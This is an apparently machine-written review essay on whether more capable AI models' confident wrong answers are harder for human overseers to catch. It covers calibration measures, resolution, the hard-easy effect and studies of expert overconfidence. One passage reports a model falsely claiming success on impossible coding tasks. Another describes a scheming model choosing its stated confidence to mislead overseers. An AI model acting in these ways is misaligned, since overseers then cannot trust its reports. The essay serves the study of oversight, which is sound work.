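# Capability and confident error: whether stronger AI models' mistakes are more dangerous to human overseers

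## The claim about capability and confident errors

People use language models to answer questions, write software and, increasingly, search documents and report what they find. Some of the answers are wrong, and a model can state a wrong answer as confidently as a right one. Researchers disagree about how this problem changes as models improve. Better models make fewer mistakes, but several works since 2021 have argued that the remaining mistakes become more dangerous, because the people supervising the models trust them more and have more trouble spotting the errors.

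*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) gives the example of a credit associate at an investment fund who has to say whether the fund may buy more of something it already holds. The associate needs the version of the fund's mandate that was in force on the day of the meeting, the clause that limits how much of the fund can be in one holding, and the fund's current value from a month-end report. None of these documents refers to the others. Suppose a model does the searching and returns "yes" with 95% confidence. The associate has not read the folder, but still signs and is responsible for the decision if the model is wrong.

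Sánchez built a synthetic folder of such documents and put 41 questions to one flagship model from each of six companies, three times each. Every reply had to include an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a list of supporting files. When the relevant files lay among irrelevant ones, the models stated a confidence of 80 or more on 72% of their wrong answers. That figure is shaky because the automatic grader failed some correct answers over details such as date formats. Under a provisional rescoring, the share drops to about half, which is still high for someone who has to sign. With only the relevant files in the folder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol rated all 123 of its answers between 90 and 100, and the grader passed 83% of them. A signer would have learned very little from those ratings about which answers to distrust.

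The associate is an *overseer*, a person who must accept, reject or check a model's output and who often knows less about the subject than the model does. *Capability* is how often a model gets tasks of a given difficulty right. The definition specifies difficulty because people give harder work to better models, so a more capable model may be wrong in daily use about as often as its predecessor was. *Stated confidence* is how certain the model says it is of its answer, either as a probability ("95%") or in words ("almost certainly"). A *confident error* is a wrong answer with high stated confidence. Each study sets its own threshold for "high", and Sánchez set it at 80.

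### The argument in four premises

An early version of the argument appears in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), which suggests that a model that is right 99% of the time may be a greater hazard than one that is right half the time, because people are more likely to rely heavily on the better one. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (March 2023) makes the claim more directly, warning that hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) "can become more dangerous as models become more truthful". OpenAI reasoned that users come to trust a model after finding it truthful on subjects they know something about. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) adds that users treat a good average score as if it showed that the particular answer in front of them was correct, and so they verify less.

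Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. Stronger models are at least as confident when they are wrong as weaker models are.
2. Overseers rely on stated confidence, and rely on it more when the source has a good record.
3. Overseers are less able to catch a stronger model's errors.
4. The fall in the number of errors does not make up for this.

The conclusion is that confident errors grow more dangerous as capability rises.

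The premise about confidence requires only that models not become less sure of their wrong answers as they improve. There is some evidence of this among small models. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a median stated confidence between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model and task tested, with hardly any change across sizes. The larger models' confidence matched their accuracy better only because they were more accurate. But the median covers right and wrong answers together, so it bears on the premise only indirectly. *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, by Han and Dunning, reports a parallel in people, with experts less overconfident than nonexperts in general but at least as confident in the answers they got wrong.

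If this premise is false, much of the argument supports the opposite conclusion. A model that lowered its stated confidence whenever it was likely to be wrong would warn overseers, and their habit of relying on stated confidence would protect them.

The premise about reliance is that confidence persuades people, and persuades them more when it comes with a good record. An associate who has seen fifty answers given at 95% confidence turn out right will probably not open the folder to check the next one. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, expect misplaced deference to become more likely when evaluators believe that a system knows more than they do, and they point out that evaluators may assume this simply because somebody is paying them to evaluate it. The underlying tendency to accept a machine's output without giving contrary evidence enough weight is called automation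 bias. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people on hard questions chosen so that the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the advice were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. This shows how readily people adopt a wrong answer as their own belief, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of a good record or stated confidence, because the main comparison was between having advice and having none.

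OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly on ratings from people who compare its answers. In *Finding GPT-4’s mistakes with GPT-4* (2024), the company wrote that as ChatGPT becomes more accurate, its mistakes become more subtle, which can make them hard for the raters to spot. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), offers an explanation. Training a model to win human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the errors that remain tend to be ones they miss. Models also make mistakes that no person would make, and reviewers do not think to look for them. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier, more hopeful study of oversight, they concluded that its human evaluators had probably done well partly because they knew things the model did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

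These are mostly reasons to expect the premise to hold. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) goes further and treats it as settled that people cannot reliably catch the errors of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) by reviewing outputs alone. Even if that is right, it describes current systems, while the premise requires a comparison between weaker and stronger ones. The premise also matters apart from stated confidence, because an overseer who ignored confidence and checked everything would still miss more of a stronger model's errors if those errors were harder to see.

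### Danger per error and total harm

"More dangerous" can mean two things, which discussions of the subject often conflate. *Danger per error* is the chance that the overseer accepts a wrong answer, multiplied by the harm that results if they do. *Total harm* is the danger per error multiplied by the number of errors. The premises about confidence, reliance and detection all concern danger per error. If they hold, a wrong answer from a strong model has a higher expected harm than one from a weak model. Whether the overseer is worse off overall depends on the remaining premise, which concerns the number of errors.

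If a model gets 20 out of 100 tasks wrong and an overseer catches 15 of those errors, 5 get through. If a stronger model gets 6 of the same 100 tasks wrong and the overseer catches only 2 of those errors, 4 get through. The share of errors that get through has risen from 25% to 67%, but the number has fallen. If the stronger model had made 9 errors and the overseer had missed the same 67%, the number would have risen from 5 to 6. For a fixed set of tasks, total harm falls whenever the number of errors shrinks by a larger factor than the danger per error grows.

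In the comparison between a model that is right half the time and one that is right 99% of the time, errors fall from fifty per hundred questions to one. The better model would do more harm on the same questions only if each of its errors were more than fifty times as dangerous. Gullibility alone could make them so only if the overseer had been catching more than 98% of the weaker model's errors. That may happen, since a sensible person might disregard everything from a source that is wrong half the time. It is more plausible that the better model does more harm because people ask it far more questions or let it handle matters in which a mistake is far more serious. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* does mention heavy reliance and more serious consequences, so this may be the intended meaning. The claim is then about what people delegate, and it could be true even of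 a model whose stated confidence was perfectly accurate.

In the GPT-4 document, alongside its warning about the danger of each error, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than its latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding false claims about the world, and 29 points higher at avoiding invented material when working from a given text. A model can make fewer errors even as each one becomes more dangerous, and neither claim settles whether users were better off. Someone deciding whether to switch to a stronger model should care mainly about total harm. After the switch, danger per error matters more, because it indicates how much their own review will protect them when the model makes a mistake.

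### The case that capability makes oversight safer

The opposing view is that a stronger model is easier to oversee because it makes fewer errors. If it also states lower confidence in the answers it is likely to get wrong, overseers can check those and accept the rest.

There is decent evidence that stronger models state their confidence more accurately. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models and scored how far each stated probability lay from the outcome. Within each generation of a model family, the larger model scored better, and the best two models roughly matched a human tester who had internet access and one minute per question. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that stated confidence tracks correctness more closely in reasoning models, which work through intermediate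 steps before they answer, than in other models. In *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right 83.8% of the time and stated an average confidence of 83.8%. Even in the folder test, Sánchez found that when Anthropic's Fable 5 had only the relevant files, 95% of the answers it rated 90 or above were right, according to the same grader that passed 83% of GPT-5.6-sol's.

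More capable models can also help overseers. In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*, people found flaws in summaries much more often when they could read a model's critique, and larger models were better at criticising their own work. OpenAI later trained a model, CriticGPT, to point out inaccuracies to the people who rate ChatGPT's answers. The premise about detection may therefore hold only for people working without good tools.

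The trend behind the opposing view does not hold for every model. *The Illusion of Certainty* also lists strong models whose average confidence was between 0.99 and 1.00 while their accuracy was between 56% and 72%. The worst performer that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested was a small model, one of Google's newest, which did worse than the company's previous generation. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that Claude models got better at predicting which tasks they could solve as their general capability rose, whereas GPT and Llama models showed no trend. New releases are not always more cautious, either. Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5.1 model declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did, and so gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones. These results suggest that developers do not always achieve well-placed confidence,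 and that an overseer cannot infer it from capability alone.

The two camps disagree less than they appear to. A person can accept that each of a stronger model's remaining errors is more likely to get past the overseer and still think the stronger model is safer overall.

Both sides are discussing honest mistakes, which are wrong answers a model gives without pursuing a hidden aim. Bowkis and colleagues use "scheming" only for a model that covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, and they argue that serious undetected errors can occur without it. The line between honest mistakes and deception is not sharp. The errors they cite in current models include GPT-5.5 falsely reporting success in 29% of samples when given impossible coding tasks. A deliberately deceptive model could choose its stated confidence for its effect on the overseer, so a good record on past questions would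 be a poor guide to its next answer.

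## How confidence on wrong answers differs from calibration

The claim that stronger models are at least as confident in their wrong answers as weaker models is about average confidence on wrong answers only. Much of the published evidence instead measures calibration, which is how well stated confidence matches accuracy over all answers. A model can become better calibrated while also becoming more confident in its wrong answers.

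### Sorting answers by confidence

A model is perfectly calibrated if, at every confidence level, its confidence equals the share of its answers that are right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be right. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) write this as P(correct | confidence = p) = p in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*.

Suppose someone answers ten questions. They state 90% confidence on five and get four of those right. They state 60% on the other five and get two right. They are overconfident by 10 percentage points in the first group and 20 in the second.

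*Expected calibration error* averages such gaps. It sorts answers into bins by confidence and weights each bin by the number of answers in it:

expected calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

N is the total number of answers and n_b the number in bin b, while acc(b) and conf(b) are that bin's accuracy and average confidence. For the ten answers the result is 15 points. *Root-mean-square calibration error* squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root:

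root-mean-square calibration error = √( Σ (n_b / N) × (acc(b) − conf(b))² )

This gives √(½ × 10² + ½ × 20²), or about 15.8 points. Squaring gives large gaps more influence, so with the same bins this figure is never smaller than the expected error.

Both figures depend on how the answers are binned, so it is risky to compare calibration errors across papers that bin differently. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) notes that the original definition of expected calibration error didn't specify a binning method. Many researchers divide the confidence scale into equal intervals. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* uses ten of these, plus an eleventh bin for answers given at exactly 100%. Others sort the answers by confidence and put a hundred in each bin.

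*Overconfidence* is a simpler measure, equal to average confidence minus accuracy. The ten answers have an average confidence of 75% and an accuracy of 60%, so overconfidence is 15 points. It equals the expected calibration error here only because confidence exceeds accuracy in both groups of answers. If four of the five answers at 60% had been right, the gaps would have partly cancelled, leaving 5 points of underconfidence, while the expected calibration error would have stayed at 15 points.

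Psychologists also use "overconfidence" more broadly. *The trouble with overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes between overestimating one's own performance, ranking oneself too high against others, and being too certain of one's beliefs. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* acknowledges that asking "how sure are you of this answer?" cannot separate the first of these from the third.

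Good calibration can also be useless. Someone who is right on 60% of questions and says "60%" every time is perfectly calibrated, yet gives an overseer no help in deciding which answers to check. What is missing is *resolution*, which Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, separated from calibration by splitting up the Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. For right-or-wrong outcomes the split is:

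Brier score = calibration term − resolution + uncertainty

The calibration term is the square of the root-mean-square error, 0.025 for the ten answers. Uncertainty is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), here 0.24. Resolution measures how far accuracy in each bin lies from overall accuracy:

resolution = Σ (n_b / N) × (acc(b) − accuracy)²

Accuracy was 80% in one bin and 40% in the other, against 60% overall, so resolution is 0.04 and the Brier score is 0.225. The person who always says "60%" has a resolution of zero.

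Weather forecasters have long known that calibration is easier to achieve than resolution. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) remarks that reliable (calibrated) forecasts are not hard to produce if they don't also need resolution. Zhu and Ebert, in notes on checking forecasts, add that statistical correction can repair calibration afterwards but cannot improve resolution. An overseer with a long enough record could learn to read a model's "95%" as "83%", but that would not help the overseer tell which of the "95%" answers are more likely to be wrong.

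Han, Lee and colleagues at the data company Scale AI report in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 had a calibration error of 34 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, against 83 for the older o1. When they replaced o3's stated confidence with random numbers, the error was 36. Their plots showed no strong relation between o3's confidence and its accuracy. The model scored better than o1 mainly because it spread its confidence over the whole scale, which lowered the average. A lower average reduces the error on a test where models are mostly wrong. Random numbers gave o1 a higher error, 45 points, because o1 got fewer answers right. Calibration error therefore changes with accuracy even when the confidence values are random.

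### Sorting answers by outcome

The alternative is to separate right answers from wrong ones and see how confident the answerer was in each group. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, studied ways of splitting the Brier score into components. Yates and Curley (1985), in *Conditional distribution analyses of probabilistic forecasts*, focused on how a forecaster's judgments differ between occasions when the event happens and those when it does not. For a question-answerer, the event is that the answer is right.

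*Confidence when wrong* is the average confidence on the wrong answers. *Separation* is the average confidence on the right answers minus confidence when wrong. In the ten-answer example, average confidence is (4 × 90 + 2 × 60) / 6 = 80% on the right answers and (1 × 90 + 3 × 60) / 4 = 67.5% on the wrong ones, so separation is 12.5 points.

Average confidence is a weighted average of the two groups, with accuracy as the weight on right answers. Rearranging that gives an equation that ties the measures together:

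confidence when wrong = accuracy + overconfidence − accuracy × separation

For the ten answers, this is 60 + 15 − 0.6 × 12.5 = 67.5. If overconfidence and separation stay the same, a more accurate answerer is more confident when wrong, as long as separation is below 100 points, which in practice it always is.

Now take a weak answerer and a strong one on the same 100 questions.

| | Weak answerer | Strong answerer |
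|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Confidence when right | 75% | 95% |
| Confidence when wrong | 65% | 80% |
| Average confidence | 71% | 93.5% |
| Overconfidence | 11 points | 3.5 points |
| Separation | 10 points | 15 points |

The strong answerer is less overconfident and separates right from wrong better. It therefore looks more trustworthy on those measures, and in most respects it is. But it is also 15 points more confident when it makes a mistake. In the equation, its 30 extra points of accuracy raise confidence when wrong by 30 points, while lower overconfidence reduces it by 7.5 and better separation by another 7.5. To match the weak answerer's 65% confidence when wrong without changing its own average confidence, the strong answerer would need a separation of almost 32 points, more than three times the weak one's.

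These are averages, and an overseer may care more about the extremes. An average confidence of 80% over ten wrong answers could mean ten answers at 80%, or eight at 100% and two at zero. That is a good reason to also report the share of wrong answers with confidence above some threshold, as Sánchez did for the folder of fund documents.

### A perfectly calibrated answerer

The strong answerer in the table is slightly overconfident, so it might seem that perfect calibration would solve the problem. It would not. Let c be the confidence attached to an answer, and let E stand for the average over all answers. If the answerer is perfectly calibrated, an answer given at confidence c is wrong with probability 1 − c. The share of wrong answers is then E[1 − c]. Each wrong answer contributes its own c to the total, so the confidence carried by wrong answers, spread over all answers, is E[c(1 − c)].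 Dividing one by the other gives:

confidence when wrong = E[c(1 − c)] / E[1 − c]

A calibrated answerer that gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 is wrong one time in ten, and its confidence on those wrong answers is also 0.9. A calibrated answerer that always gives 0.6 has a confidence of 0.6 on its wrong answers. The first answerer's confidence on errors is 30 percentage points higher only because it is more capable, so high confidence on errors is not a defect in itself.

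A calibrated answerer with 90% accuracy could be much less confident when wrong, though. Suppose it gives 80% of its answers at full confidence and the other 20% at 0.5. It is still calibrated and still right 90% of the time, but all its errors are now among the answers at 0.5. An overseer who checked only those answers would look at 20 in every 100 and find all ten mistakes. If the answerer instead gave every answer at 0.9, its confidence would not help the overseer choose which answers to check.

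Rewriting the formula shows what separates these two:

confidence when wrong = accuracy − Var(c) / (1 − accuracy)

Var(c) is the variance of the stated confidence, which for a calibrated answerer equals Murphy's resolution. The answerer that always says 0.9 has a variance of zero, and the other has a variance of 0.04. Both have a calibration error of zero, so comparing their calibration errors would not reveal this difference.

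Language models choose their words partly at random, so they may answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Yang and colleagues sampled models repeatedly and found wrong responses even on questions that the model nearly always solves. A model that solves a question nine times in ten and states 90% confidence has judged its ability correctly, even on the runs where chance produces a wrong answer.

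Yang and colleagues distinguish confidence in a model's ability to answer a question from confidence in one particular response. A response already written is either right or wrong, so the ideal confidence in it is either 1 or 0. An overseer has a single response to judge, so a model that rechecked its answer and noticed a mistake would serve them better than one that reported its usual success rate, even if both were calibrated.

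### Getting limits from published tables

Published tables often give accuracy and calibration error, sometimes average confidence, and less often confidence on wrong answers. Two inequalities recover part of the missing information.

Overconfidence is the weighted average of the gaps between confidence and accuracy in each bin, with positive and negative gaps allowed to cancel. It cannot exceed the average of the gaps with their signs removed, which is the expected calibration error, and that in turn cannot exceed the root-mean-square error. Hence:

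average confidence ≤ accuracy + root-mean-square calibration error

The other inequality uses the fact that nobody can be more than 100% confident when right. Putting that maximum into the weighted average gives:

confidence when wrong ≥ (average confidence − accuracy) / (1 − accuracy)

Han and colleagues report that o1 had an accuracy of 8.0% and an average confidence of 93% on Humanity's Last Exam. Its average confidence when wrong was therefore at least 85 / 92, or 92.4%. If the model was on average no less confident when right than when wrong, it was also at most 93%, so the table's figures determine it almost exactly. The lower bound is much weaker for accurate models. For the strong answerer above, it is only 3.5 / 10, or 35%, while the true figure is 80%.

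A table that reports only accuracy and calibration error sets an upper limit on average confidence, but calculating the lower limit on confidence in wrong answers requires the average confidence itself, so the two limits can't be combined. A large calibration error might even come from underconfidence.

In practice, all four models in the table by Han and colleagues exceed the ceiling by roughly one to three points. For o1, accuracy plus error comes to 91%, below the stated average of 93%. The way the software calculates the error would explain this. Scale Labs uses code by Hendrycks and colleagues at default settings, according to its *Humanity's Last Exam* page. The version of that code in pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics* puts 100 answers in each bin and then adds up every bin except the last, which holds the most confident answers. With 2,500 questions, the missing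 bin contains 4% of the answers, and the ceiling becomes accuracy + 0.98 × error + 4 points. All four models fall within that ceiling, allowing for rounding.

### The hard-easy effect

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and less overconfident, or even underconfident, on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect. In tests with two possible answers, people switch from overconfidence to underconfidence when they get about 75% of the questions right.

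Language models are also overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* had 11 models guess the age at which a person of a given sex and minimum age would die, and state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. When the guess had to be within one year, their average stated confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. With 20 years allowed, their average stated confidence was 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. OpenAI's o3 was about 35 points overconfident on Humanity's Last Exam and about 13 points underconfident on simple arithmetic word problems.

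The effect matters for comparing models because any given test is easier for a stronger one. Suppose three models give 90% confidence for every answer. One with 60% accuracy is overconfident by 30 points, one with 90% accuracy is not overconfident, and one with 97% accuracy is underconfident by 7 points. A chart of their overconfidence would look like steady progress in self-knowledge, even though all three are 90% confident when they are wrong.

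Researchers dispute whether the effect reflects anything about the mind. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, examined why studies that plotted stated probability against true probability found people too cautious, while studies that plotted accuracy against stated confidence found them too sure. They showed that both results can arise in a simple model where people's inner judgments are perfectly calibrated but their reports of those judgments contain some random error. The answers given with the highest confidence then include many whose stated confidence was raised by random error, so the accuracy of that group falls short of its stated confidence.

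Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, added two further sources of the pattern, one of which is the limits of the confidence scale. Confidence cannot go above 100%, so when someone gets every question right, random error in their confidence can only make them underconfident.

The other is that accuracy appears in both quantities being compared, since overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy. Juslin and colleagues illustrate this with four groups who are truly 75% accurate and 75% confident. Luck in the choice of questions gives them scores of 80, 70, 80 and 70. The groups that score 80 look underconfident by 5 points and those that score 70 look overconfident by 5, so a perfect hard-easy effect appears even though the groups do not differ.

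In 17 data sets from the researchers' own laboratory, each 10-point rise in accuracy went with a 6.3-point fall in overconfidence. After the researchers corrected for the ends of the scale and for the accuracy term that both measures share, the fall was 2 points, which they could not distinguish from zero. They warn that errors in the two corrections may have added up. Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, proved that even a judge who is perfectly calibrated on each question will nearly always show this hard-easy effect across a series of tests, as will a judge who gives confidence ratings without reading the questions. In Merkle's view, we therefore can't infer anything about how good a judge is from the presence of the effect.

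Harvey (1997) argued that some overconfidence remains even when questions are chosen fairly, and that those who attribute it to random error are using the word "overconfidence" for something different from what psychologists had set out to explain.

Evidence from Juslin and colleagues suggests that the real effect is small for people answering two-choice general knowledge questions. The life-expectancy test gives a better reason to think it is real in some language models. The researchers calculated the true probabilities from US life tables, so luck in the accuracy scores could not produce the pattern, although the ends of the scale might still contribute. For each point of difficulty, overconfidence rose by 0.17 points in the five reasoning models and by 0.73 in the six ordinary chat models. The figure for Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 3 was 0.996, about what a model would score if its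 confidence did not vary with difficulty. A difference that large between models is informative, even though Merkle may be right that merely finding the effect is not.

Even if the effect is real, it would be little evidence of how confident models are when they are wrong. When overconfidence falls between a weak model and a strong one on the same test, part of the fall comes from the rise in accuracy.

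### The selection problem

A stronger answerer also makes its mistakes on different questions. The questions it still gets wrong tend to be harder or to make the wrong answer look right, so its errors are not comparable with a weaker answerer's.

Juslin and colleagues show that overconfidence depends on how questions are chosen. They compared 95 groups of people who had answered questions picked by researchers with 35 groups whose questions were drawn at random, for instance from all the cities of a certain size in a country. Average confidence was 73% on both kinds of question, but accuracy was 64% on the picked questions and 72% on the random ones, so overconfidence was 9 points on the picked questions and 1 point on the random ones. Difficulty did not fully explain the difference, because among hard sets matched at 65% accuracy, overconfidence was still 10 points on the picked questions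 and 5 on the random ones. This is probably because people who write tests favour questions with surprising answers, on which normally sound reasoning leads people to the wrong answer with their usual confidence.

Suppose 30 of the weak answerer's 40 errors are on difficult questions, where it states 60% confidence, and 10 are on trick questions, where it states 80%. Its average confidence when wrong is (30 × 60 + 10 × 80) / 40 = 65%. The strong answerer gets the 30 difficult questions right but gets the same 10 trick questions wrong, also stating 80% on them, so its average confidence when wrong is 80%. That is 15 points higher, although the two answerers state the same confidence on every question they both get wrong.

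Testing whether a model has become surer of its mistakes therefore requires comparing it with its predecessor on the same questions, ideally ones that both got wrong. The same caution applies to comparisons between human experts and nonexperts, such as Han and Dunning's. Using the same test is not always enough. Humanity's Last Exam accepted an exact-answer question for review only if several leading models had answered it incorrectly. For those models, the exam is a collection of picked questions in Juslin's sense, and they are probably more overconfident on it than users would find them elsewhere. Later models were not used in the filtering, so some of their apparent improvement in calibration may come from taking a fairer test.

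Matching the questions shows whether the model's behaviour has changed, but the uncorrected average is also useful to an overseer because it describes the mistakes they will actually see. The credit associate who receives the strong answerer's work will see errors stated with an average confidence of 80%, whatever the cause.

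## Whether human experts are more confident when they are wrong

Psychological studies comparing experts with nonexperts offer a first test of the idea that those who answer more accurately are at least as sure of their mistakes as those who answer less accurately. Han and Dunning come closest to testing this directly, and they found that experts were at least as confident as nonexperts when both were wrong. Research on other tasks complicates the answer, because some kinds of expert are much better than others at judging how confident to be.

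### Experts and nonexperts on the same questions

Han and Dunning compared experts and nonexperts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. According to Dinerstein's *'Trust Me, I'm an Expert'* (2024), they identified experts by professional title or degree, recruited nonexperts online, and asked everyone questions about the field. Participants also gave a percentage for how likely each answer was to be right.

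One climate question was whether the average air temperature had risen by about 3.1 °C over the past 100 years. The real figure is less than half that. One statistics question was whether a result of p = 0.03 means that the null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no effect, has a 3% chance of being true. It doesn't, because the p-value is the chance of seeing data at least as extreme as these if there were no effect. People who use statistics for a living often mix the two up. One investment question was about someone who buys $1,000 of stock on margin, using $500 of their own money and $500 borrowed, and sells after the stock has lost half its value. That person has nothing left, because the $500 from the sale goes to repay the loan.

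The experts got more answers right than the nonexperts, were less overconfident overall, and were more confident in their correct answers. But on the questions they got wrong, they were at least as confident as the nonexperts. The John Templeton Foundation, which funded the research, explains in *the overconfidence game* that both findings can hold because the experts were less overconfident as a result of being right more often. Resolution, or how much accuracy differs between levels of confidence, was low in both groups. If an expert gave one answer at 90% confidence and another at 70%, a listener could learn about as little from the difference as if a nonexpert had given them.

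Dinerstein also reports that the experts' better calibration disappeared once the researchers adjusted for question difficulty, and that experts then showed "greater overconfidence than citizens". The adjustment makes sense because the hard-easy effect makes experts look better calibrated in an unadjusted comparison. But it can introduce the selection problem, since questions that experts get wrong as often as nonexperts get ordinary questions wrong are likely to be unusually misleading. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the experts had no real advantage in calibration than that they were actually worse.

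Experts may be more confident in their wrong answers simply because they learned some of those answers in training, not because they are vain. Someone who has never heard of a p-value will have to guess whether a statement about it is true, and should report 50% confidence. A psychologist who learned the wrong definition as a student has a reason for the answer and will probably be more confident. If so, the size of the effect should depend on how many questions involve misconceptions that only trained people hold, and a different set of questions might give a different result.

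Dinerstein mentions other possible causes, which are that experts spend most of their days on tasks that are easy for them, and that schools and employers reward people for displaying knowledge but often don't penalize wrong answers. The pattern also held when the researchers identified experts by years of experience instead of titles and degrees.

For the argument about capable models, equal confidence is already enough, and on that point the three fields agree.

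### Claiming to know things that do not exist

Researchers can also test whether people are sure of something false by asking them about invented things. Psychologists call it *overclaiming* when people say they are familiar with a made-up term, product or person. Such a claim cannot be correct, so there is less room to argue about whether the question was fair.

*Experts are especially prone to claiming they know more than they do* (Fradera, 2015) describes five studies by Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning with 570 participants. People rated how familiar they were with items from a field, some of which were made up, such as "pre-rated stocks" in finance. In the first three studies, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance, biology, philosophy or literature claimed to recognise more of the made-up items in that field, even after the researchers controlled for how much each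 person claimed to know in general.

To test whether these people were simply showing off, the researchers warned some participants in the fourth study that the list contained invented items, which gave anyone trying to impress a reason to spot them. The warning made people more cautious, but the self-rated experts still overclaimed more than the others. In the last study, an easy quiz on US geography made participants feel they knew the subject well, and they then overclaimed more about it.

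Fradera writes of "experts", but the original paper mostly measured how expert people thought they were. In *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024) looked at actual knowledge and found the opposite. The more people knew about a topic, the less likely they were to claim to know terms that do not exist. The evidence came from 17 of their own studies pooled together, comparisons of experts with novices in medicine and developmental psychology, and an experiment that manipulated expertise. Knowledge reduced overclaiming most among people who thought of themselves as experts, who are also the most inclined to overclaim. Knowledgeable people decided more automatically whether they knew a term, while less knowledgeable people were more likely to deliberate and may have convinced themselves that a nonexistent term was familiar.

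The two papers are compatible because feeling expert is different from being expert. People who feel more expert make more false claims than others who know as much, but people who know more make fewer false claims than others who feel equally expert. Atir and colleagues describe the protection that real expertise gives as "modest".

This can be consistent with the results from climate science, statistics and investment. Dunning worked on both of the 2024 papers, but the overclaiming research measures how readily people make a false claim, whereas Han and Dunning asked how sure people were of the false answers they had given. An expert could fall for two fake terms where a novice falls for five, and still be just as certain about those two. The tasks also call on different abilities. Someone who knows the vocabulary of finance can notice that "pre-rated stocks" is not part of it. A psychologist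 who has misunderstood p-values can't spot the error that way, because the misunderstanding is part of what the psychologist believes they know.

### The Dunning-Kruger effect

*Unskilled and Unaware of It*, a 1999 paper by Justin Kruger and David Dunning, reported that people who scored in the bottom quarter on tests of humour, grammar and logic were on average at the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 62nd. The Dunning-Kruger effect is this tendency of poor performers to overestimate how well they do. Kruger and Dunning argued that this happens because people often need the same skills to do a task well and to notice that they have done it badly. Luck must account for some of the gap, since anyone who scores below their usual level on the day will seem to have overrated themselves.

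Many people misread the Dunning–Kruger effect as meaning that the ignorant are more confident than the knowledgeable, and there is evidence against that claim. In *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy*, researchers gave people a knowledge test and averaged each person's confidence on right answers with their confidence on wrong ones, counting the two equally so that knowledgeable people could not score higher merely by having more right answers. Confidence still rose with knowledge. The trend ran from 2.0 for people who got 28% of the test right to 2.7, just above the middle of the scale, for people who got 97% right. The correlation was fairly weak, at 0.26, and the rise might have come from confidence on right answers, wrong answers or both. The result is consistent with experts being surer of their mistakes but does not establish it.

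The Dunning-Kruger effect concerns how people rate their overall performance, so we cannot infer from it how confident anyone is in a particular mistake. Nonexperts may overrate themselves more because they make more mistakes, even if experts are more confident in each of theirs. Dinerstein uses the term for experts' confidence in their errors, which is close to the reverse of its usual meaning.

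*Are experts overconfident?* (2023), a review covering several disciplines, finds that experts tend to rank themselves too low against their peers but are overconfident in most other respects. The finding about rank is based on a limited number of studies.

### Experts' estimates of quantities

People often give an estimate as a range, such as four to six million dollars for the cost of a project. If they are 90% sure of each range, about nine in ten should contain the true value. Most people's ranges are much too narrow. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, reviewed the early experiments and found that between 20% and 50% of true values fell outside ranges that should have missed only 2% of them.

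McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, tested whether expertise reduces overconfidence. They asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals to answer 40 questions with ranges they were 90% sure contained the correct value. Half the questions were about the university, such as what share of its students were postgraduates, and half were about the IT industry, so each group was expert on only one topic. The professionals were older and more often male than the students, so a simple comparison of the two groups could not have separated the effect of expertise from the effects of age and sex.

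On questions with a percentage for an answer, the experts' ranges contained the truth 44% of the time and the novices' ranges 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. The experts centred their ranges closer to the truth, which should have raised their hit rate, but they also made them narrower, which lowered it again. In effect, the experts used their extra knowledge to give more precise ranges, and were still about as overconfident as the novices.

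On questions about quantities, such as how many undergraduates were enrolled, experts did somewhat better, with 43% against 36%. McKenzie and colleagues suspect this was an exception, because the true values for the IT questions averaged over 27 billion and students probably found it hard to make their ranges wide enough for such large numbers.

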